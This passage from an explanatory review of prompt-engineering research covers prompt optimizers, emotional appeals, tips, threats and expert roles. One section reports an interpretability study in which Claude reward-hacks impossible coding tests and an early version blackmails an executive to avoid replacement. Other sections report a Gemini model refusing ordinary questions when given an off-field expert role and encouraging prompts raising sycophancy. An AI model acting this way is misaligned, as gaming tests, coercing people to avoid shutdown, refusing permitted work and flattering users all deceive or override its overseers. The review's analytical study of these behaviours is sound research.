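Current optimizers also compare their candidates on shared questions, but some of their apparent gains are still due to luck. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the gain was luck. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a file of instructions, on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The tasks were MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from more than one paragraph.

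For each run, they took the question-by-question differences between the selected prompt and the starting prompt, and subtracted the average to remove any true gain. They then flipped the signs of these differences at random to simulate a candidate with no real advantage. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer had scored, kept the best one, and repeated this process 20,000 times. The table gives gains in points out of 100, but the scoring scales differ somewhat between rows.

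| Optimizer and task | Candidates | Questions for choosing | Apparent gain | Median gain from chance | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The optimizers SkillOpt and GEPA both had reported gains of 6 points on MATH-500, but only GEPA's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. SkillOpt made 20 attempts on 50 questions, and chance alone typically produces a 6-point gain under those conditions. GEPA made three attempts on 100 questions, and its gain was above the 95th percentile of gains simulated by chance alone.

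The simulation is a useful warning, but it can't replace a held-out test. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt's score rose by 15.6 points on the HotpotQA questions used for selection but fell by 3.2 points on held-out questions.

In other recent experiments, optimized prompts kept anywhere from almost none to most of their gains on test questions. In *SPLICE* (2026), a paper on another prompt optimizer, the winning prompt on a sentiment task scored 59.9 percent against the starting prompt's 54.0 on the questions used for selection, but 56.3 against 56.2 on the test questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts that differed from their starting prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

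Prompts chosen on a small set of tasks can still work on new ones. Lumer and colleagues chose the prompts for their research agent on only 24 tasks, and those prompts raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks. This gain was clearly real, though smaller than the one on the original 24 tasks.

### The coin-flip study

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested how often optimizing a prompt works better than leaving it alone. They ran six optimization methods on four tasks, three times each, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the model. They gave each search 20 training questions and scored the resulting prompt on 100 test questions. Of the 72 optimized prompts, 49 percent scored below the zero-shot baseline, a plain prompt with no examples.

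If optimization had no effect, about half the runs would fall below the baseline by chance, which matches the overall figure. But the results differed by task. On HelpSteer2, which is based on a dataset for training models that rate answers, all six methods beat the baseline on average, by up to 6.8 points. These averages suggest, but don't establish, that every HelpSteer2 run beat it. If so, 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks fell below the baseline, somewhat more than the half expected by chance.

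Results were poorer on a second model, Amazon's Nova Lite. Of the 24 combinations of method and task, 14 scored below the baseline, three tied with it and seven scored above. The largest gain was 2.1 points and the largest loss was 4.4. Five of the six methods scored below the baseline on HelpSteer2, the one task with reliable gains on Claude Haiku, so those gains depended on the model as well as the task.

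Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps only when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. A prompt that happens to specify that format then produces a large, real gain. They suggest a ten-minute check for this kind of possible gain before running a search. They also tested whether prompts need to be optimized jointly when several model calls work together, by trying every combination of ten prompts for one agent and ten for another. The best prompt for one agent didn't detectably depend on the other's prompt, which removes one of the usual arguments for elaborate optimizers.

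In general, prompt optimization does better than a coin flip. *LangProBe* (2025), a benchmark of programs built on language models, found median relative gains of 6.3 to 18.1 percent for different optimizers on Llama models, although some programs got worse. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports that GEPA raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA from 40.3 to 63.3 percent. The starting score was low, but the gain is far too large to be luck. Failures may not be random either. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) argues that they depend on how well the type of edit suits the type of task.

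Chen's main experiment replaced existing optimizers with a minimal procedure that shows a model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, and keeps the prompt that scores best on validation questions. The procedure doesn't analyze failures or improve earlier prompts. With GPT-4.1-mini, it matched GEPA's average accuracy over six tasks with 55 percent fewer evaluations, although GEPA remained ahead on some reasoning tasks. Since generating prompts and keeping the best one can work this well, a winning prompt's unusual wording may be something the model happened to write once in a prompt that scored well, rather than something the search discovered by learning from its mistakes.

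### When strangeness needs explaining

A strange prompt found by search first has to beat both its starting prompt and no prompt on held-out questions. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh questions removes the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. Detecting smaller effects takes many more questions. If two prompts give different results on a fifth of the questions, it takes about 500 questions to reduce the standard error of the difference in their scores to 2 points.

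Researchers must also not use the test questions to choose which prompt to report. In one comparison, Chen followed an earlier protocol that takes the five prompts with the best training scores and reports whichever does best on the test. He notes that this makes the absolute scores too optimistic.

Even if a strange prompt really improves performance, the strange part may not be the cause. The prompt should also beat ordinary prompts from the same search, and it should lose its advantage when someone replaces the strange part with ordinary text in the same format. For the Star Trek prompt, this could mean keeping the two-part layout but replacing the captain's log with a plain "Solution:". Repeating the search several times would also help, because if Star Trek prompts kept winning, the result would be much harder to dismiss as chance than a single win.

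The Star Trek prompt hasn't passed even the held-out test. "Take a deep breath" has, but it did no better than the plain prompt "Break this down."

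## Do emotional appeals, tips and threats change how well a model performs?

Some people try to motivate a model by telling it that the answer matters to their career, offering it a tip, or threatening to shut it down. Most tests have found almost no average gain from such appeals, and in a few models threats and flattery lower accuracy by several points. The appeals would make sense to a human colleague, but a model has no use for money, so if offering a tip raises accuracy, the surface meaning of the offer doesn't explain why.

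### Eleven sentences and a 115 percent gain

The best-known claim that emotional appeals improve performance comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its method, EmotionPrompt, adds one of 11 sentences, based on psychological theories of motivation, to the end of an ordinary task prompt. The most famous is "This is very important to my career." Others tell the model to take pride in its work or ask whether it is sure of its answer.

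The tests covered six models (Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, BLOOM, Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4) on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. The main result was a relative gain (the increase divided by the starting score) of 8 percent on Instruction Induction and 115 percent on BIG-Bench.

Some of the starting prompts came from people and others from APE, an early automatic prompt search. These are the average scores over the six models:

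| Tasks and source of the prompts | No added sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, people | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Instruction Induction with five solved examples, people | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction with five solved examples, APE | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
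| BIG-Bench, people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures are means of gains in the last column. On BIG-Bench, the best sentence raised the score by 17 percent with human-written prompts and by 213 percent with prompts from APE, for a mean gain of 115 percent. The 8 percent figure is the mean of the four best-sentence gains on Instruction Induction.

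The 213 percent increase is so large because the starting score was tiny. The score rose from 2.39 to 7.47, only about 5 points on the BIG-Bench scale, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the performance of human experts. Even with the best sentence added, APE's prompts did worse than human-written prompts with nothing added.

### The best sentence and the average sentence

The bigger problem is that EmotionPrompt's reported score is the best from 11 sentences, while the original prompt was a single prompt with one score. On Instruction Induction with human-written prompts, the best sentence beat the original prompt by 3.6 points, but the average sentence beat it by only 0.3. More than nine-tenths of the reported gain therefore came from picking the best sentence after seeing the scores.

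The winner's curse alone could produce a gain of that size. If 11 useless sentences had scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would beat the average by about 3.2 points. A standard deviation of 2 points is modest, and scores for the 60 system messages in the *Star Trek* experiment varied slightly more on one model.

Some of the sentences may really be better than others, but showing that would take a held-out test. Comparing results on the two sets of tasks offers a rough check. The career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench.

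The sentence that scored highest on BIG-Bench mentions the user's career too, but it also gives two ordinary instructions, to include a confidence score and to briefly explain the main reasons for the answer. Asking for reasons could help in the same way as asking for steps, so even a real gain from this sentence wouldn't show that the emotional appeal helped.

With human-written prompts, adding emotional sentences lowered the Instruction Induction scores of three of the six models on average, although Li and colleagues reported consistent improvement on all six. GPT-4 fell from 80.75 to 78.96, and BLOOM and Flan-T5-Large also fell. Vicuna gained the most, rising from 44.91 to 50.56.

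### What the original researchers thought was happening

Li and colleagues argued that the added sentences enrich the model's representation of the original prompt. They measured how strongly each word influenced Flan-T5-Large's output when it judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Many of the added sentences increased the influence of the words in the original instruction. Positive words such as "confidence" and "success" also had a lot of influence, contributing more than half of the total on four of eight tasks.

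This is weak support for the explanation, because a word can strongly influence an answer without making it more accurate. Flan-T5-Large is also a poor model for testing the explanation, since it gained the least of the six models even from the best sentence, and the average sentence made it worse. And in a sentiment task, words like "success" may matter only because the task involves detecting positive language.

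A model can score higher on truthfulness while giving less information, as Vicuna did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods. Averaged over the 11 sentences, the share of Vicuna's answers that counted as true rose from 77 to 82 percent, but the share that gave any information fell from 32 to 5 percent. With one sentence, a request to take another look, every answer counted as true and none was informative. ChatGPT improved on both measures, with true answers rising from 75 to 80 percent and informative ones from 53 to 68 percent.

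Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 open-ended questions, and the answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9 percent higher on average. But they compared only one answer from each kind of prompt per question. Adding raters makes each answer's rating more precise, but doesn't show how much GPT-4's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. In one of the two cases that the researchers count as failures, the answer to the emotional prompt used more absolute language, such as "completely" and "will not". They suggest that phrases like "You'd better be sure" may have caused this, in which case an appeal for care made the model sound more certain.

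### A replication with newer models

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gain using the average sentence instead of the best one. They found a gain of 4.42 percent on BIG-Bench and 2.58 percent across all the benchmarks.

Their figures match the table's rows for human-written prompts and leave out the rows for APE. The omission matters on BIG-Bench, where adding an emotional sentence more than doubled the score of APE's prompts on average, from 2.39 to 5.20. ChatGPT and GPT-4 account for about three-quarters of that rise. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score less, to 3.44. The added sentences may therefore partly make up for a bad prompt, but it's unclear whether they have to be emotional to do so.

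Vaugrante and colleagues then ran their own experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They chose 150 questions by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks to avoid the errors common in such benchmarks. For each question, they picked one of the emotional sentences at random, to measure the average effect rather than the effect of whichever sentence scored best by chance. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task.

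The emotional sentences raised accuracy by 1 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = .74). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the sentences had no effect. If the test used all 4,500 answers in each condition, a p-value of .74 fits a difference of about 0.3 percentage points better than a full point. The largest gain, 8.7 percent for the smaller Llama 3 model on 150 questions, wasn't significant either.

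This is good evidence against a large general benefit, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a point or so. It also used different tasks and mostly newer models, so it doesn't show that the sentences did nothing for the models of 2023. In the same experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues found no overall gain from "Let's think step by step", which had a very large effect on an older model.

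### Tips, threats and a shutdown notice

The idea of tipping a model spread through social media. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early experiment, inspired by a social media post, that offered tips from $1 to $1,000. Google co-founder Sergey Brin claimed that "models tend to do better if you threaten them."

The Wharton group that had studied step-by-step prompts tested both ideas. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, compared a plain prompt with eight variations:

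- "This is very important to my career!"
- a tip of $1,000 or of a trillion dollars (two separate prompts)
- a threat to kick a puppy, to punch the model, or to report it to HR (three separate prompts)
- an email announcing that the model will be shut down unless it gets the question right in all 100 trials
- a story in which the model is an expert who needs money for their mother's cancer treatment and will earn a billion dollars for good work

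Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, or 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

On GPQA, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were small. For example, the career prompt and the plain prompt differed by 4 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MMLU-Pro, 10 of the 40 comparisons were significant. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about two in each set would be significant by chance, so the prompts probably had some real effects, but these didn't form a pattern that would make tips or threats useful.

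The clearest effect came from the shutdown email, which sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro and also lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA. The researchers read the answers and found that the models were discussing the email instead of answering the question. In this case the literal content of the prompt does explain the effect, because the usual response to an email is a reply.

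The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points, the only notable improvement. It's hard to say which part of the story caused the gain, because it also includes an expert role, an instruction to complete the task fully and an offer of money. Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of that model, since it didn't appear in the others.

### Rude, polite and threatening versions of the same question

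Two studies by Dobariya and Kumar suggest that threats can do more harm in other models. One of them, *Mind Your Tone* (2025), found that GPT-4o answered 80.8 percent of questions correctly with very polite wording and 84.8 percent with very rude wording. The study used only 50 questions, so the 4-point gap equals two questions.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same number of questions and ten runs for each tone, and the gap in accuracy shrank to 0.4 percentage points. The paper then used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and added flattery and threats. A typical threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The models had to answer with a single letter.

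| Model | No prefix | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by nearly 7, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. Dobariya and Kumar report that this gain is statistically significant, but their test measures how much the score varies when the model answers the same 570 questions again, not how much it would vary with a different set of questions. The gain amounts to only seven or eight questions.

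Flattery and threats have opposite surface meanings, but both lowered the performance of GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's performance more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models respond to encouragement or fear as a person would. Perhaps any emotional text before the question distracts these two models, but testing that would require neutral text of the same length. The threatening prefixes also contain insults and predictions of failure, so the threat itself may not have caused the drop.

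*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects of politeness when it tested three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, on questions from six subjects. Very rude wording lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less sensitive to tone, and most of the effects were no longer statistically significant when the researchers pooled the subjects.

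### Why large swings on single questions don't help

A prompt change that has little effect on average accuracy can still have a large effect on individual questions. In the Wharton experiment, changing the prompt raised accuracy on some GPQA questions by as much as 36 percentage points and lowered it on others by as much as 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain on a single question was 28 points and the largest drop was 35.

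Chance probably accounts for some of these swings. With 25 trials per prompt, a 36-point rise means nine more correct answers. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly with either prompt, a rise of nine or more will still occur about 0.8 percent of the time. The GPQA tests covered 198 questions, eight variations and five models, which makes 7,920 comparisons. If a tenth of them involved questions like this, chance would produce about six such rises.

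Even if a prompt really does change accuracy on individual questions, users can't benefit unless they know which questions it helps. Suppose a threat raises accuracy by 30 points on ten questions and lowers it by 30 points on ten others. A user gains nothing on average by adding the threat to all 20 questions or to a few chosen at random. To find out which questions benefit, the user would have to run each one many times and check the results against known answers, and someone who has those answers doesn't need the model. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

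Some researchers have tried to make that prediction automatically. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, first measured what happens when a user expresses happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in a short sentence before the question. Across six benchmarks, a fixed emotion usually changed accuracy very little. The GSM8K math problems were typical:

| Model | No emotion (%) | Lowest with an emotion (%) | Highest with an emotion (%) |
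|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97 | 94.62 (surprise) | 95.42 (sadness) |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 (anger) | 94.90 (happiness) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.00 | 94.62 (anger) | 95.12 (happiness) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93 | 93.74 (surprise) | 94.15 (happiness) |

Placing the sentence in the middle or at the end of the problem also made little difference. Rewriting the problem itself lowered accuracy much more. The version that expressed surprise reduced it by 6.6 to 7.8 points, depending on the model. The rewriting may have made some problems unclear or even changed them, so the surprise didn't necessarily cause the drop.

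Stronger emotion didn't have much more effect than mild emotion. Zhao and colleagues compared openings such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid" on medical exam questions, and found only a slight downward trend. The effects were larger and less consistent on SocialIQA, which asks about people's feelings and intentions, so an emotional sentence could plausibly affect how a model reads the situation.

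They then trained a small neural network, EmotionRL, to choose one of the six emotions for each question. They recorded which emotions led the main model to a correct answer on each training question, and the network learned to predict this from the question's content. On new questions from five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions, with modest gains over using no emotion.

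This suggests that the effect on individual questions isn't pure noise. But the average of six fixed emotions is an easy standard to beat, because it includes the ones that lower performance. A stronger comparison would be with the emotion that worked best on the training questions. The method also requires a large set of questions with known answers and six runs of the model on each, which someone typing "I'm desperate, please help" doesn't have. As Zhao and colleagues conclude, a fixed emotional sentence is not a dependable way to improve performance.

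### Cheerful prompts and flattering feedback

An emotional sentence can also change behavior that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotional prompts affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, with intensities from 1 to 10, and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more. They added the prompts to factual questions and to requests for feedback on arguments, math solutions and poems.

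Positive wording slightly increased accuracy. Human-written encouraging prompts raised it from 91 to 93 percent, and joyful ones raised it to 92.6 percent. Prompts expressing anger or insecurity made almost no difference.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4o mini compare its feedback with and without the emotional text and pick the more positive of the two. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and a higher score means the emotional text led to more positive feedback.

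| Emotion and author of the prompt | Arguments | Math | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, human | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Joy, GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement, human | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Encouragement, GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Insecurity, human | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Insecurity, GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive prompts increase sycophancy. If they are right, this is a clear example of an effect that readers wouldn't expect from a prompt's wording, since encouraging a model is different from asking it for praise. A search that scored prompts only on factual questions could keep an encouraging sentence because it raised accuracy by a point, and nobody would notice that the model's criticism had become less honest.

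The evidence is thin, however. All six scores for positive prompts written by GPT-4o mini are above 0.5, but three of the six for positive prompts written by humans are below it. A more positive reply is also not necessarily sycophantic, since a model might match a user's cheerful tone without changing its judgment of the work. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so its tendencies could have affected the result at every stage.

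The accuracy gains are even less certain. The score without any emotional text should be the same whichever emotion is being tested, but it ranged from 89 to 93 percent. That range is twice the biggest gain. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no significance tests. Their main results also average over the intensity levels, so the results don't show whether stronger emotion has a stronger effect.

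### Emotion directions inside a model

All of these experiments compare prompts with answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked at the activations in between. Its paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions.

The researchers started with a list of 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

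To check that the vectors tracked more than emotional vocabulary, they used prompts that differed only in a single number. In one example, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers then used activation steering to test whether the vectors affect behavior. They gave Claude programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as a very short time limit. Claude could still pass the tests by reward hacking, for example with a shortcut that worked only on the numbers in those tests. In the example they describe, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when Claude considered cheating. Across the set of tasks, adding that vector to the activations made reward hacking more common,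 while adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

They found effects in the same directions in a scenario where the model, playing an email assistant, discovers that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of cases. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

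Steering didn't always leave signs in the text. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, Claude cheated more and also wrote outbursts in capital letters. Raising the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but Claude's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and stresses that they don't show the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional claim has only partial support. In people and animals, emotions reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, but the experiments on Claude show changes in output without that wider reorganization. This dispute is about what to call the patterns and doesn't affect the steering results.

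The results make it plausible that emotional text could change how a model behaves, but they don't show that a pleading sentence raises accuracy. The researchers added the emotion vectors directly, at strengths they chose, whereas a sentence like "This is very important to my career" may barely activate any of them. The vectors also mostly reflect the text the model is processing or about to write, so any response to a plea might fade before the model reaches its answer. The steering experiments measured cheating and blackmail, while the studies of emotional prompts mostly measured accuracy on exam-style questions.

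An experiment could test whether a pleading sentence improves accuracy through its emotional content. Researchers would check that the sentence improves accuracy on held-out questions, and record the emotion vectors with and without it. They would then keep the sentence in the prompt but suppress the vectors it had activated. If the improvement disappeared, the emotional content would be a good explanation for it.

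The known effects of the "desperate" vector give little reason to want a plea to activate it. A plea that did might score best in an automatic prompt search by making the model cheat.

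## Do expert roles and characters give a model what they describe?

In most tests on factual questions, an expert role such as "You are a world-class physicist" doesn't reliably raise a model's accuracy, let alone to the level of the expert it describes. Even so, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing Pretend* that guidance from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI recommends assigning roles.

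A role can also change the tone of an answer, its format, and whether the model answers at all. These changes can look like changes in knowledge, because a scoring program usually marks both refusals and correct answers it can't parse as wrong.

### A math teacher, a coin and a police officer

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, argued early on for giving models roles. They put the same two messages before every question. In the first, the user told ChatGPT that it was, for example, an excellent math teacher. In the second, ChatGPT accepted the role. The researchers had sampled several acceptances and picked the most immersive one.

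Roles raised accuracy on 10 of 12 sets of questions, and ChatGPT already scored above 97 percent on the other two. Accuracy rose from 53.5 to 63.8 percent on AQuA, the multiple-choice math set, and from 23.8 to 84.2 percent on joining the last letters of several words. Roles also beat "Let's think step by step" on nine of the 12 sets.

Kong and colleagues suggest that a role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. Their scores fit this well. Roles raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on the three tasks where ChatGPT didn't normally write out steps, but by only 3 points on the nine where it already did. If they're right, a prompt about being a good teacher leads the model to write out steps even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

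Some roles came close to asking for steps, though. For a task about people swapping objects, the role was a recorder who would "fully record the whole process". For a task about coin flips, it was a coin that always knew which side was up.

The researchers also compared eight roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems:

| Role | AQuA (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
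| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| (no role) | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Math rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The police officer role did as well as the mathematician role on SVAMP and got one fewer question right on AQuA, so most of the gain didn't depend on mathematical expertise. The math teacher role did best, but it led the mathematician role on AQuA by only nine questions out of 254. Its wording was also the best of four versions the researchers had compared on the same questions. The plainest version, which only assigned the role of math teacher, scored 57.1 percent.

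### 162 roles and no rule for choosing one

In the largest test of roles on factual questions, none of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over using no role, and some lowered it. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as friend or mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models from four families.

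Matching the role to the subject helped very little. The model did better on law questions as a lawyer than as a doctor, but the average advantage of a matching role was 0.4 percentage points. Telling the model it was talking to someone in a given role worked slightly better than telling it to be that person, which is hard to explain if the role supplies expertise.

Zheng and colleagues then tested ways to choose a good role automatically. They tried the role most similar to the question, the role that had done best on training questions, and classifiers trained to predict the best subject or role. Most of these methods barely beat picking a role at random, and on the Qwen model they did worse.

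Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy substantially, but with 162 roles tried on each four-option question, at least one will often produce the right answer by luck.

The choice of role still affects a model's answers more than small changes in wording do, even though Zheng and colleagues couldn't predict which role would improve them. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases for every model and every dataset, including the datasets with objective questions.

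### World-class experts and a four-year-old

Basil and colleagues repeated the test on harder questions with six models from OpenAI and Google, three of them reasoning models. They used GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. As in the Wharton group's test of tips and threats, each model answered every question 25 times per prompt. The roles included world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

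On GPQA, no expert role significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly raised accuracy for five of the six models, and there were nine significant drops. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with five expert roles. The engineering expert, for instance, raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

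The researchers' baseline used a standard system prompt that already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what an expert role adds to that description. A role might help slightly more when the model has no system prompt.

When assigned an expert role from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. It followed the surface meaning of the role literally enough to refuse, even though a prompt that made it an economist hadn't removed its knowledge of physics.

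### A 44-point gain that may be a formatting effect

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues make a much stronger claim for roles in a newer paper, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026). They combined expert roles with a request for step-by-step thinking and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. They report that the combination beat both a plain prompt and "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of cases, by as much as 44 points.

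The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Khan and colleagues report only the best role and position for each model and benchmark. For the open models, they tried each of two roles in three positions. Even if those six prompts and the two baselines were all equally good, one of the six would score highest up to three-quarters of the time. They ran no significance tests.

The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23 to 67 percent. Guessing among five options gives 20 percent, but the same model scored about 85 percent on GSM8K without a role, so the 23 percent baseline probably understates its ability at AQuA. The scoring program took the first text that matched the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and may often have misread the answers to the baseline prompts. If so, the role mainly changed how the model wrote its answers.

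Results for unsuitable roles support the same conclusion. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9 percent on AQuA when given the role of a poet. A model that was only bad at algebra should still get about a fifth of the questions right by guessing, so most of the outputs in the poet role probably contained no answer that the program could read.

### Can a model play dumb but not smart?

A simple account explains why expert and ignorant roles have such different effects. A model has learned from text by people who make mistakes, so it can imitate them and withhold an answer it would otherwise give. But telling a model that it is an expert can't give it facts it didn't learn in training. An expert role can help only if the model has some ability it doesn't use by default.

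This account fits the contrast between Kong and Wharton. In 2023, ChatGPT didn't write out its steps on some tasks, so a role could help by getting it to do so. Newer models write out more of their steps by default. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, who worked on the Wharton report, similarly says people assumed that personas would really help, "but it matters less today".

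The evidence on ignorant roles is more mixed. The math rookie role did worse than no role in Kong's experiment, and all three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA. Basil and colleagues also found that roles implying greater ignorance tended to do more harm. However, the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA by 9.8 points, which isn't what the account predicts. Basil and colleagues treat that as a quirk of the model, which is reasonable for one result among many.

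Khan and colleagues ran a closer test by changing one word. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered scores by an average of 4.5 percent across six models and three benchmarks. But replacing it with "top", which means nearly the same thing, lowered them by 2.6 percent, and so did deleting it. They had picked each role and position for how well it worked with "expert", so almost any edit would probably have lowered the score. Only the remaining 2 percent or so can plausibly be due to the meaning of "amateur".

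Roles that don't imply ignorance can also lower performance, so imitation of ignorance can't be the whole explanation. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical questions and found that telling them to respond as a practicing physician gave consistently lower accuracy than other prompts. Phi-3 Mini fell from 48.0 to 26.5 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, often lowered performance, even in the largest models it tested.

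The account is probably right that a role can't supply missing knowledge, but a drop in accuracy could come from imitation, refusal, distraction or a change of format. Reading the answers would help distinguish these causes, since a model imitating a layperson should make the kinds of mistakes laypeople make. Researchers could also check whether a model's activations still contain the correct answer when it writes a wrong one. Khan and colleagues leave the question of how roles change internal representations to future work.

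### Deeper answers that break the rules

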